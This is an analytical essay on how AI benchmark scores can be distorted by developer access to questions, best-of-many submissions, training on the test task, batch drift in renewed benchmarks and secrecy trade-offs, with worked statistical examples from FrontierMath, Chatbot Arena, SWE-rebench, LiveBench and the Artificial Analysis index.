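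Testers can keep questions from the developer of an open-weight model by running the model through another host. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through Fireworks for data security, after checking on public benchmarks that the model did equally well on that host. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch tested only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large, a modest loss of precision in return for keeping the questions from a developer that could train on them.

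### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer that owns a test already has the questions and doesn't need to collect them from its logs. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems were instructed not to email them or use online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

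The extent of that support became clear in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many contributors had not known who was paying for their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

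Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised on LessWrong and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed the 25% score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

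Some critics wanted the agreement in writing, although one contributor doubted that this would be very reassuring and asked how anyone would check whether OpenAI had kept to it. Others thought a ban on training didn't address the main problem. A commenter on *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to validate a model that grades reasoning steps, which could then help to train other models. A company that has the questions and solutions can also score hundreds of experimental models and keep whatever changes raise the score. Part of the final model's score then comes from this selection, even if the company never trains on the problems.

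The holdout set was supposed to settle such doubts. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that the set already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then announced that the set would have 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called this an illusion of a holdout. He argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay others to do the same, and that no rival company sees the problems in advance.

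Romer is right that this would be affordable. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* put the pay for writing a problem at $300 to $1,000, citing Epoch's job advertisements. If solving one costs about the same, all 50 answers would cost at most $50,000. But somebody at OpenAI would have to decide to cheat and involve outside mathematicians, who might talk. Withholding the solutions also keeps OpenAI from accidentally training on them or casually using the problems to compare model versions. That protection has since weakened, because a model like Fable 5, which solves 87% of Tiers 1–3, could produce most of the answers.

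None of these critics showed that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath. OpenAI also had little time to exploit the problems for o3, since Epoch had begun collecting them only a few months before the model was announced. It has had much longer for its later models, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. If access raises scores, it probably raises them more for newer OpenAI models, which would make OpenAI's trend line too steep. OpenAI's access doesn't affect comparisons between other companies' models.

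Access also let OpenAI publish scores from tests run under its own conditions. It reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing time, or that the scores may have differed because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems. A reader who compared OpenAI's score for one model with Epoch's score for another could easily mistake this difference for progress.

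### The best of 27 attempts

A developer can also raise its score on a test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. According to Trask and colleagues, one leading company tested 27 private variants there and then published the top scorer.

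Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on 500 items and publishes only the highest score. If each variant has a 50% chance of solving any item, the standard error of each score is sqrt(0.25/500), or 2.24 points. If the scores are also independent and roughly normal, the highest will be on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect to publish about 54.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. The usual 95% interval around that score, 50.1% to 58.9%, just misses the true 50% because its formula doesn't account for picking the highest score.

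The gain rises quickly with the first few variants and slowly after that:

| Variants submitted | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
| 27 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points |

Reporting the best of several variants inflates the score more on a small test. On a test with 41 items, the number of private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best of 27 variants would score about 16 points too high.

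In reality the variants' scores are correlated, because all the variants answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between their scores is r, the expected excess is multiplied by sqrt(1 − r). Wang found that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between different models. That would reduce the excess from 4.5 points to 3.2, and variants of one model are probably more strongly correlated, which would reduce it further. Even a gain of two or three points can change which model leads a close ranking.

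*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena and named Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes against the other model. Some of that gain can be real, because a developer that tests ten variants may find one that people prefer. The researchers' experiment on the live leaderboard is stronger evidence that scores can rise without a better model, because they gained an advantage even by submitting identical or nearly identical models.

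Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying they invited all developers to submit models for testing. This answers the complaint about unequal access, but the best of many scores is too high even when every developer can submit. The ranking favours developers who make more attempts than others, and the trend line becomes too steep if the number of attempts grows each year.

Secure hardware doesn't help here, because the developer needs only the score. The owner has to limit what developers learn from each attempt. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to do this, called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This keeps the developer from building on many small lucky gains. In the example with 27 variants, a margin of 10 points would nearly always leave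 the developer with its first score, which is right on average. But it would also hide a real improvement of 5 points.

Testing the chosen model again on fresh items avoids that drawback. The winner of the 27 variants would score 50% on average in a second test. ARC Prize (2025) used this approach in its 2025 contest. Entrants saw their semi-private scores during the contest, and ARC Prize scored their final entries once on the private set after the contest closed. Arena could do something similar by counting only votes cast after the developer chooses which variant to release.

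## Do private tests give fairer comparisons between model generations?

If a benchmark's questions stay secret, last year's model and this year's can both take a test that neither has seen. The newer model then doesn't benefit from the extra year that public questions have to spread into training data. A fair comparison also needs the owner to keep the questions and scorer unchanged, and somebody to run the older model before its developer retires it.

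Even an item kept off the web may not be new to the model. In the literature cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts, one of the most common ways information about a test reaches a model is that training and test items come from the same source. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, is a private set of 132 programming tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they ask for changes to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. If a project's maintainers later publish a fix for the same problem, newer models may have trained on that fix even though nobody leaked the task.

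### Practising for a test nobody has seen

A developer can also prepare a model for a private test without seeing any of its questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, has a benchmark called AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are office projects that span several simulated weeks. The firm keeps the tasks secret, but it publishes the agent's instructions, a description of the agent's tools, the 500-turn limit, the instructions for one type of grading and an example dataset. A developer could use these to write thousands of similar projects and train a model on them. The model's score would probably go up even though it had never seen the private tasks.

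In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for any use, during training, of knowledge about the tasks on which people will evaluate the model. Unlike training on the test items, this isn't cheating, and developers have good reasons to do it, since customers often want help with the same kinds of task. But it distorts comparisons between generations, because developers can't prepare a model for a type of test that doesn't exist yet, so newer models tend to be better prepared.

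Their remedy is to give every model the same practice. Before the test, they train each model a little further on the same set of examples of the task, none of which are test items. A model that has already practised gains little from this, while one that hasn't gains a lot. With invented numbers:

| | As released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 45% | 58% |
| Newer model | 60% | 62% |
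| Difference | 15 points | 4 points |

In this example, 11 of the 15 points came from the newer model's better preparation. In the actual experiments, newer models scored higher on both MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Once all the models had the same practice, the newer ones' lead largely disappeared. This doesn't mean the field made no progress, because newer models also tend to use more computing power. MMLU and GSM8K are public, but the same thing could happen with a private test, since this kind of practice doesn't require the test items.

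Testers can make this adjustment only if they can train the models, and outsiders rarely have that kind of access to the leading closed ones. The adjustment also assumes that the extra training is enough to make the older model as prepared for the test as the newer one.

Developers who check their training data usually look for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from a range of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and reworded versions of the same problem. A check like this can show that a model hasn't trained on the test items, but it can't show, and isn't meant to show, how much the model gained from practising the same kind of work.

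Whether practice makes a comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is supposed to show. Training models on command-line work is a legitimate way to make them better at it, but it exaggerates progress if the scores are used as evidence of general ability. The gain can also be very narrow, as in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues. A private test of MuSR puzzles would have shown that whole gain as progress.

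### A study of sixty benchmarks, four of them private

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. This is the main evidence against relying on private tests. The paper advises benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

Their saturation index compares the scores of the best model and the fifth-best model, s1 and s5, with the noise to be expected on a test of n items:

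noise = sqrt((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n)

saturation index = exp(−((s1 − s5)/noise)²)

The index is 1 if the two models score the same, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 times the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

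The count of 29 depends heavily on the square root of n in the first formula. The standard error of a score normally depends on n itself, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 400 items counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth-best 80%, the noise is 11 points and the index is 0.45, which they class as moderate saturation. With the usual formula, the noise would be 2.5 points and the index practically zero. When they tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). Comparisons between types of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

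The study included only four private benchmarks. The best possible result for secrecy would have been that none of them were among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks. But chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time even if secrecy made no difference, so a simple count could not have reached the conventional 5% threshold. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values, which contain more information than a count. But if those values have a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is plausible for numbers spread between 0 and 1, the averages for private and public benchmarks would have to differ by about 0.4 to be significant. The average index differed by only 0.09 between the youngest benchmarks in the study (0.51) and the oldest (0.60), so the study might miss an effect of secrecy even if it were four times as large as the effect of age. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would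 take about 20 private benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues write that their result rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. This claim is too strong, because their data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

The index measures whether the five best current models are far enough apart to rank, not whether a test compares generations fairly. Suppose five new models all score 98% on a private test on which last year's best model scored 40%. The test is saturated and can't rank the five, but its scores correctly show that all of them are far better than last year's model at these tasks. Akhtar and colleagues themselves point out that saturation can be a sign of real mastery.

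A test can even count as saturated because it is too hard. Their definition requires the best models to be near the highest achievable score, but that score is unknown for most benchmarks, so they use the best score so far. If the best model solves 3% of 100 items and the fifth-best solves 2%, the index is 0.98. They call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Private benchmarks that experts have deliberately made very hard may start out in this state.

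Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. If one of two equally able models has memorised part of the test, its higher score makes the models look easy to tell apart, and the saturation index falls.

So the study is poor evidence for or against the claim that private tests give fairer comparisons. Its most useful suggestion is that developers learn what a benchmark is like even if they never see its items, and that years of work towards a fixed target bring the leading models' scores together. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish this, but it is what we would expect if developers train on the test task. They recommend larger tests, regular updates and rules for when to retire a benchmark.

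### Artificial Analysis's shift to private tests

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of a model's results on several benchmarks, and in 2026 it repeatedly increased the weight of private tests. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, doubled their weight to 40% to make it harder for AI companies to game the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised it to 45%, according to a copy of the firm's announcement in the newsletter The Code. Version 5, released in late October, raised it to 60%.

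These percentages cover tests with different degrees of secrecy. The firm counts CritPt, a physics benchmark, as private because the solutions are hidden. It also sends questions to developers' services when it tests their closed models, so most of its private tests would count as semi-private under a stricter definition.

The best open model trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open model with 46. Kimi's developer had promised to release the weights but hadn't yet done so. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. IT之家 concludes that the private questions removed points that some models had gained through optimisation for public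 tests.

That may be part of the explanation, but the new version changed much more than who could see the questions. It added three benchmarks, removed four, replaced CritPt with the harder part of a new edition, and changed the weights. The results on the individual benchmarks don't fit IT之家's explanation very well either:

| Benchmark | Questions | Weight | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
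| HLE-Diamond | public | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 37% | Claude Opus 5.5 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 15% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% | GPT-6 Astra 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 15% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28% | Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% |

According to IT之家, open models trail most noticeably on the two public benchmarks. HLE-Diamond alone adds 3.1 points to Kimi's gap with Opus 5.5 on the index (10% of 31 points). Terminal-Bench-Science adds at most 4.4 points, because Opus 5.5 scored no higher there than Astra. But on the private programming test, an open model beat one of Google's best models.

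However, both of these public benchmarks were new to the index, and a new public test is almost as unfamiliar to existing models as a private one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on two tests of command-line work are more suggestive. It leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but scores only 34% on the newer Terminal-Bench-Science. The comparison of successive Kimi models found that this model had stated hidden rules from Terminal-Bench, so exposure may have helped it on the older benchmark. It may also have been trained more on that style of task, or be weak at science.

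Comparing a model's results at different levels of reasoning effort helps to separate the explanations, because the training data stays the same. Between low and high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score varied by 20 points in version 4.3 and by 29 in version 5. GPT-6.1 Sol's range doubled to 20 points. Memorised answers narrow this range because they help most where the model would otherwise fail. But under the simple formula for memorisation, removing them could double the range only if the model had memorised half of the old test. More likely, version 5's harder tasks widen the differences between strong and weak performers.

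If the gap between open and closed models had stretched to the same degree, it would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The other 6 to 8 points must have other causes, which could include contamination of the old tests, new subjects in which open models are weaker, and different models at the top of each group. Open models were also behind before version 5. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2026), reports that the gap had already reopened in 2025. A harder test could make an existing lag more visible even if no model had trained on the old test.

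### Why the index scores don't form a series

The best score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026, when version 4.0 came out, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, and in late October its successor, Opus 5.5, led with 58. These four scores come from four different versions of the index, so the drop from 63 to 58 doesn't show that Anthropic's best model got worse. To make the scores comparable, the firm would have to score the older models on the newer version.

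The larger share of private questions in version 5 of the index may make comparisons between today's models fairer, but it can't yet do so for models several generations apart. Globaia, whose website charts the progress of AI models since 2023, stopped using the index in November because only the newest models had been rescored on the new version.

The scoring of a private benchmark can also change while its questions stay the same. Later in September, after adding AA-Briefcase to the index, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that judge which of two answers is better, and soon afterwards changed how it calculates ratings from their judgments. When it adds a model, it freezes that model's AA-Briefcase rating for use in the index. Unless the firm recalculates the frozen ratings after every scoring change, the ratings of an old and a new model may not be comparable, even if both were tested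 on the same private tasks.

Smaller revisions are much easier to follow. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its benchmarks and updated another benchmark. It could then report that scores had risen slightly and the rankings were largely the same.

The firm now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which it released with version 5. The index uses item response theory to place models released since November 2022 on one scale, with a method based partly on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots capability against release date using this index, not the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index is the better choice for measuring trends, though the usual reservations about linked scores apply.

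### How to measure what secrecy adds

To find out how much difference secrecy makes, a tester could write a large pool of items, choose half at random to publish, and keep the other half private. Random selection makes the halves about equally hard. The tester would then give both halves to every new model for several years, under the same conditions, and also to some models that finished training before the publication date. The effect of exposure between an old and a new model is

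exposure effect = [public(new) − private(new)] − [public(old) − private(old)]

Suppose the old model, which couldn't have seen either half, scores 52% on the public half and 50% on the private half, while the new model scores 78% and 68%. The old model's 2-point gap shows how much easier the public half is. The new model's gap is 10 points, so exposure accounts for about 8 of the 26 points it appears to have gained on the public half. This subtraction works less well near the top of the scale, where all gaps shrink, so log-odds are better for comparing high scores.

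Such an experiment needs many items. Under Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the exposure effect has to exceed about 6 points to be significant with 500 items in each half, or about 3 points with 2,000.

The evidence so far falls short of this design. The comparison of GSM8K with a newly written counterpart matched difficulty carefully, but it was made at one point in time, not across a series of model generations. ARC Prize has tested models on public and semi-private tasks for longer, but those sets differ in difficulty. Artificial Analysis has some of the necessary material. Its version of AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, uses 657 private tasks held out from a larger benchmark, and its ITBench-AA mixes public and private scenarios. But ITBench-AA has only 59 scenarios, so if half of them are public, an exposure effect of 20 points could still be noise.

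Comparing public with private items also can't detect training on the test task, because such training raises scores on both halves. To measure its effect, the tester could first give all the models the same training on the task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, or add a third set of items that covers the same subject in an unfamiliar format. If a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points on the private half but only 5 on the third set, most of the 20-point gain probably comes from training on that type of test.

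## Can constantly renewed questions replace a fixed test?

A private test is useful only until somebody leaks it. A renewed test avoids this problem by using questions written after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised them. The owner can publish each batch after the models have answered it, because the next batch will be different. Comparisons between old and new models are fairer when neither has memorised the questions, but each batch may be harder or easier than the last.

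### Where the new questions come from

Many renewed tests use material that already carries a date. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A tester can use the contest dates to score a model only on problems published after the model's cutoff date, when its training data ends. For newer models, the tester uses later problems.

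*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to 1,000 questions in six categories, from mathematics to following instructions. Some questions ask the model to correct typos in a recent scientific abstract or to put the shuffled plot of a new film back in order. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, mainly from the oldest and easiest tasks, and the owners keep new questions private for a month.

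*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of tasks for programming agents. Its software searches GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, for reported problems that somebody has since fixed. A language model works out how to install each project, and the software checks that the project's tests fail before the fix and pass after it. About 450,000 code changes yielded 21,336 tasks.

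Timed competitions supply new problems that experts have already written and checked. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics contests held in 2025. If testers run the models soon after a contest, developers have little time to train on its problems.

A program can also generate questions from a template. In LiveBench's zebra puzzles, several people stand in a line, and the model has to work out from clues who has which nationality, favourite food or hobby. With five people and five attributes, there are 120^5, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements, so memorising puzzles doesn't help. The test's owner can keep the difficulty nearly constant by using the same number of people and the same kinds of clue. White and colleagues criticise another template-based test for staying equally hard over time. Constant difficulty makes a test less useful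 for ranking the newest models, but it helps when tracking a trend across model generations.

### A harder batch or a weaker model?

Suppose a benchmark has a new batch of questions every quarter. Model A scores 60% on the first batch, and its successor, model B, scores 57% on the second. The owner then runs A on the second batch too:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 48% |
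| Model B | not run | 57% |

B looks 3 points worse than A if we compare B's score on the second batch with A's score on the first, but B is 9 points better when both answer the second batch. A's drop of 12 points between batches suggests that the second is harder, but A may also have trained on some of the first. If A would have scored 54% on the first batch without that training, the second batch is only 6 points harder. We can't tell from A's two scores which explanation is right, but B's lead on the second batch is valid either way, as long as neither model has seen those questions.

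Results from other models can help separate the explanations. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month of its release. Jain and colleagues found no drastic change over the same months for GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro or the Claude 3 models, so the problems can't have become that much harder. Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable. DeepSeek had therefore probably trained on the older LeetCode problems.

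Smaller changes are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 scored 31.1% on SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025 and 26.7% on those from March and April, while the average score of the other twelve entries rose by about one point. Contamination could explain this, but so could chance. The published standard errors of about one point cover only variation between runs. Because each batch has little more than 100 tasks, the choice of tasks adds an error of about 4 points to each score.

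The SWE-rebench leaderboard's later batches had only about 50 tasks each. These are the shares of tasks that four models solved, with January's scores from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, AI-Radar and the leaderboard's own notes:

| Model | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 59.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
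| GLM-4.7 | 51.3% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.5% | 43.8% | 57.4% |

(The first column comes from a copy of the SWE-rebench leaderboard stored in January, which apparently covers December's tasks.)

Three of the four models lost 8 to 10 points in January, and all four gained 13 to 17 in February. The best score on the leaderboard fell from 63.3% to 52.9% and then rose to 65.3%. Anyone who read these three scores as a trend would have concluded that the field got much worse and then recovered within two months.

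February's tasks may have been easier, but SWE-rebench also changed its rules that month. It removed an 80-step limit and the worked examples in the prompt, and for some tasks it gave agents the names of the functions that the tests call. This last change prevents the naming fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Someone would have to run January's tasks under February's rules to separate the two effects.

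*GLM-5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes SWE-rebench as "decontaminated, time-robust evaluation". The model scored 42.1% on January's tasks but 62.8% on February's, so its score depends on which month's tasks are used.

### How well the repairs work

A simple fix is to score all models on questions from the same period. Jain and colleagues used only problems published since September 2023, which left 349 of the 511. The contest sites labeled 36% of these problems easy and 25% hard, compared with 36% and 24% of the full set, so the mix of difficulty hardly changed. But this period begins two months before GPT-4o's stated cutoff, so that model may still have had an advantage. Each newer model shortens the period, and older models need new runs once it no longer includes the problems they were tested on.

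At each update, LiveBench runs all its current models on the new questions and keeps most of the old ones. White and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.997 between successive versions. High correlations are expected, because successive versions had about 90% of their questions in common. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. Over the two updates, the average score of models included throughout fell by about 1.2%. If monthly updates continued at that rate, the test would become about 7% harder in a year, and a chart of each month's best score would understate progress.

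Readers can avoid this error by comparing models on the current leaderboard, but only while the older models remain on it. Under its plan for monthly reruns, LiveBench keeps at most 50 models, with about two versions from each family. The test's content has also changed. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) collected scores from 21 datasets in seven categories, while the original test had 18 tasks in six. If the overall score is still the average of the categories, adding the seventh has reduced the weight of each of the others.

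SWE-rebench's scores can be used to test how well shared models link two batches, because eleven models have scores for both December and February. On average they gained 7 points, but Gemini 3 Flash lost 7.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking gained 17. An analyst who used only one of these models to link the batches could have misjudged the shift by 10 points or more.

Even with all eleven anchors, the data don't show whether February's best model was better than December's. Claude Opus 4.5 led in December with 63.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led in February with 65.3%. Subtracting the average shift of 7 points from the February score puts the newer model 5 points behind. But the three strongest anchors gained nothing on average, and using only those puts it 2 points ahead. Both models took January's tasks, and Opus 4.6 led by 9 points according to Wizwand, or by 8 according to AI-Radar. That direct comparison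 is the best evidence, although with 48 tasks the lead could be chance.

Larger batches would reduce this noise. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which extends the collection to other programming languages, reports that GLM-4.7 solved 17.2% of 60 Go tasks. The 95% interval, from 8.7% to 25.8%, is so wide that it contains the scores of all seven models tested. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the team has since moved to larger batches, beginning with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. For a model that solves half the tasks, this reduces the standard error from about 7 points to under 5, but the oldest tasks in a batch are already months old when the models attempt them.

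Comparisons over long periods remain difficult because so few models stay on the leaderboard. In early May 2026, only 34 of its 97 entries had scores for the February tasks. Running all 34 five times would cost roughly $7,000 at the leaderboard's listed rates, so money isn't the main obstacle. Anyone can now fill some of the gaps, but only for models that are still available, because Andriushchenko (2026) has published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks in monthly sets with ready-to-run software environments.

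### Can a model know the answer to a new question?

A question's date offers little protection if the model's cutoff date is wrong. Developers don't always publish a cutoff, and a stated one may not cover newer text used in later stages of training. Jain and colleagues use the model's release date when the developer gives no cutoff, and SWE-rebench flags any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Relying on the release date is safer, but it rules out a properly dated test on launch day, because no questions newer than the model exist yet. For example, SWE-rebench's February tasks all predate the version of GPT-5.4 it tested on them, which is dated 5 March.

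A model with web access may be able to look up answers it hasn't memorised. The fix for every SWE-rebench task is public, and so are the original versions of the abstracts to which LiveBench adds typos. SWE-rebench turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Another agent, Junie, has no such setting, so the team checked by hand that its results didn't rely on searches beyond the task's original GitHub project. That project contains the fix, so the check, as described, may not rule out that Junie found the answer there.

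New questions can also resemble old ones. White and colleagues make this objection to tests that only change the numbers in known mathematics problems, but it also applies to their own generated puzzles, because a developer can write a similar program and train a model on millions of zebra puzzles. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 SWE-rebench tasks for training agents as well as testing them. Renewing the questions therefore stops models from memorising the test items, but developers can still train models on the same kind of task.

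Questions are easy to renew when they come from contests or GitHub, but collecting them automatically lets in faulty tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether human reviewers would consider a task's tests fair. It was right in 67% of 413 cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. They warn that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the description alone. If the share of such tasks varies between batches, scores will vary too.

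Hard questions written by experts cost much more. One commenter quoted $300 to $1,000 per problem for FrontierMath. At that price, replacing a sixth of a 300-problem test every month would cost $15,000 to $50,000 a month, not including the cost of checking the new problems. Frequent replacement also leaves less time to find mistakes. Epoch AI needed about 18 months to discover how many FrontierMath problems were faulty. In a test that replaces all its questions every six months, the faulty ones would have affected the scores and been replaced long before then.

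### Should competitions set the standard?

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that the field should rely much more on competitions. They consider leakage the most important problem in evaluating generative AI, and would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, every published benchmark counts as leaked, and a semi-private one can be used only once. A competition avoids the problem by giving all entrants the same new task at once. The organiser can also run entrants' programs offline, as in ARC Prize's contest, though this excludes the leading closed models.

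Some competitions use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on GitHub issues collected in the meantime. Freezing the models gives better protection than a cutoff date, because the organiser knows that the models existed before the questions did.

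Competitions can still leak answers in other ways. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, entrants could read the answers from the files' timestamps. Sculley and colleagues describe several such cases, although nearly all of them work at Kaggle, which Google owns, and so have an interest in promoting competitions.

The argument is convincing for choosing among systems that exist today, but much less so for measuring long trends. Sculley and colleagues put robustness against leakage ahead of reproducibility, and they want people to view evaluations as "results from a point in time". A trend line needs results from many points in time on one scale. Successive competitions often have different tasks, rules and entrants, so their results can't be put on one scale. Sculley and colleagues warn that frequently updated benchmarks risk "moving the goal posts", but a new competition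 with a new task is an even bigger change. They also recommend meta-analyses, which combine the results of many competitions. These could show which techniques tend to win, but without shared entrants or tasks they can't show how much better this year's winner is than last year's.

Organisers could make competitions more useful for tracking trends by repeating the format each year and running past winning programs on the new problems. Organisers can't keep closed models, so for those, testers could run a fixed private set alongside the renewed questions, much as NAEP kept its long-term series alongside its main test. The renewed questions would give a fair comparison of current models, and the fixed set would connect their scores to those of models no longer available.

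## What is lost when a test is kept secret?

A fixed private test set can make this year's models comparable with older ones, but only its owner can see the questions. People who prefer open tests think too much is lost by keeping the questions secret. If the questions, answer key and outputs are public, anyone can look for errors, rerun the test, judge whether it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and study which problems a model fails and why.

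*Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) argues for complete openness. The survey classes about a quarter of its benchmarks as private or only partly public. Nobody can verify the published results of one of these, AraSTEM, because its makers did not release its 11,637 questions. The survey recommends dealing with contamination in other ways, such as using blind test sets or regularly replacing the data. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) adds that outsiders find it hard to tell why a score on a closed benchmark changed. HELM, by contrast, publishes its questions and outputs, which allowed Batzner and colleagues to find out why some of its scores differed from their own.

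### How secrecy changes what developers train for

Keeping a test secret doesn't rule out contamination, because testers send semi-private questions to developers' servers, and private questions may come from public sources. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, therefore went too far when they wrote that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model can't train on a benchmark.

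A better argument for secrecy concerns incentives. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues take this argument from economic models in which an examiner sets the rules and the examinee then decides where to put effort.

Suppose customers care equally about coding and legal work. With the same budget, a developer can raise its model's coding score by 20 points and its legal score by nothing, or raise both by 15. These are the gains on the test:

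| | Everyone knows the test covers only coding | The owner secretly picks one subject at random |
|---|---|---|
| Train for coding only | 20 | 10 on average |
| Train for both | 15 | 15 |

If the developer knows the test will cover coding, it does best by training only for coding, and customers gain an average of 10 points instead of the 15 they would gain from broad training. If the subject is secret, broad training is better for the developer too. Truong and colleagues cite a model in which the most efficient result requires some randomness. In another model, the examiner can do better than the best open scheme by announcing that it will choose randomly between two sets of scoring weights, if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the examiner does.

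In this example, a public test that gave both subjects equal weight would reward broad training just as well as a secret one, so secrecy helps only if the test leaves out some of what people care about. Secrecy also fails if developers can guess the subject. Once a developer is more than 75% sure that the test will cover coding, training only for coding again gives the higher expected score, because 75% of 20 points is 15, which is what broad training gains.

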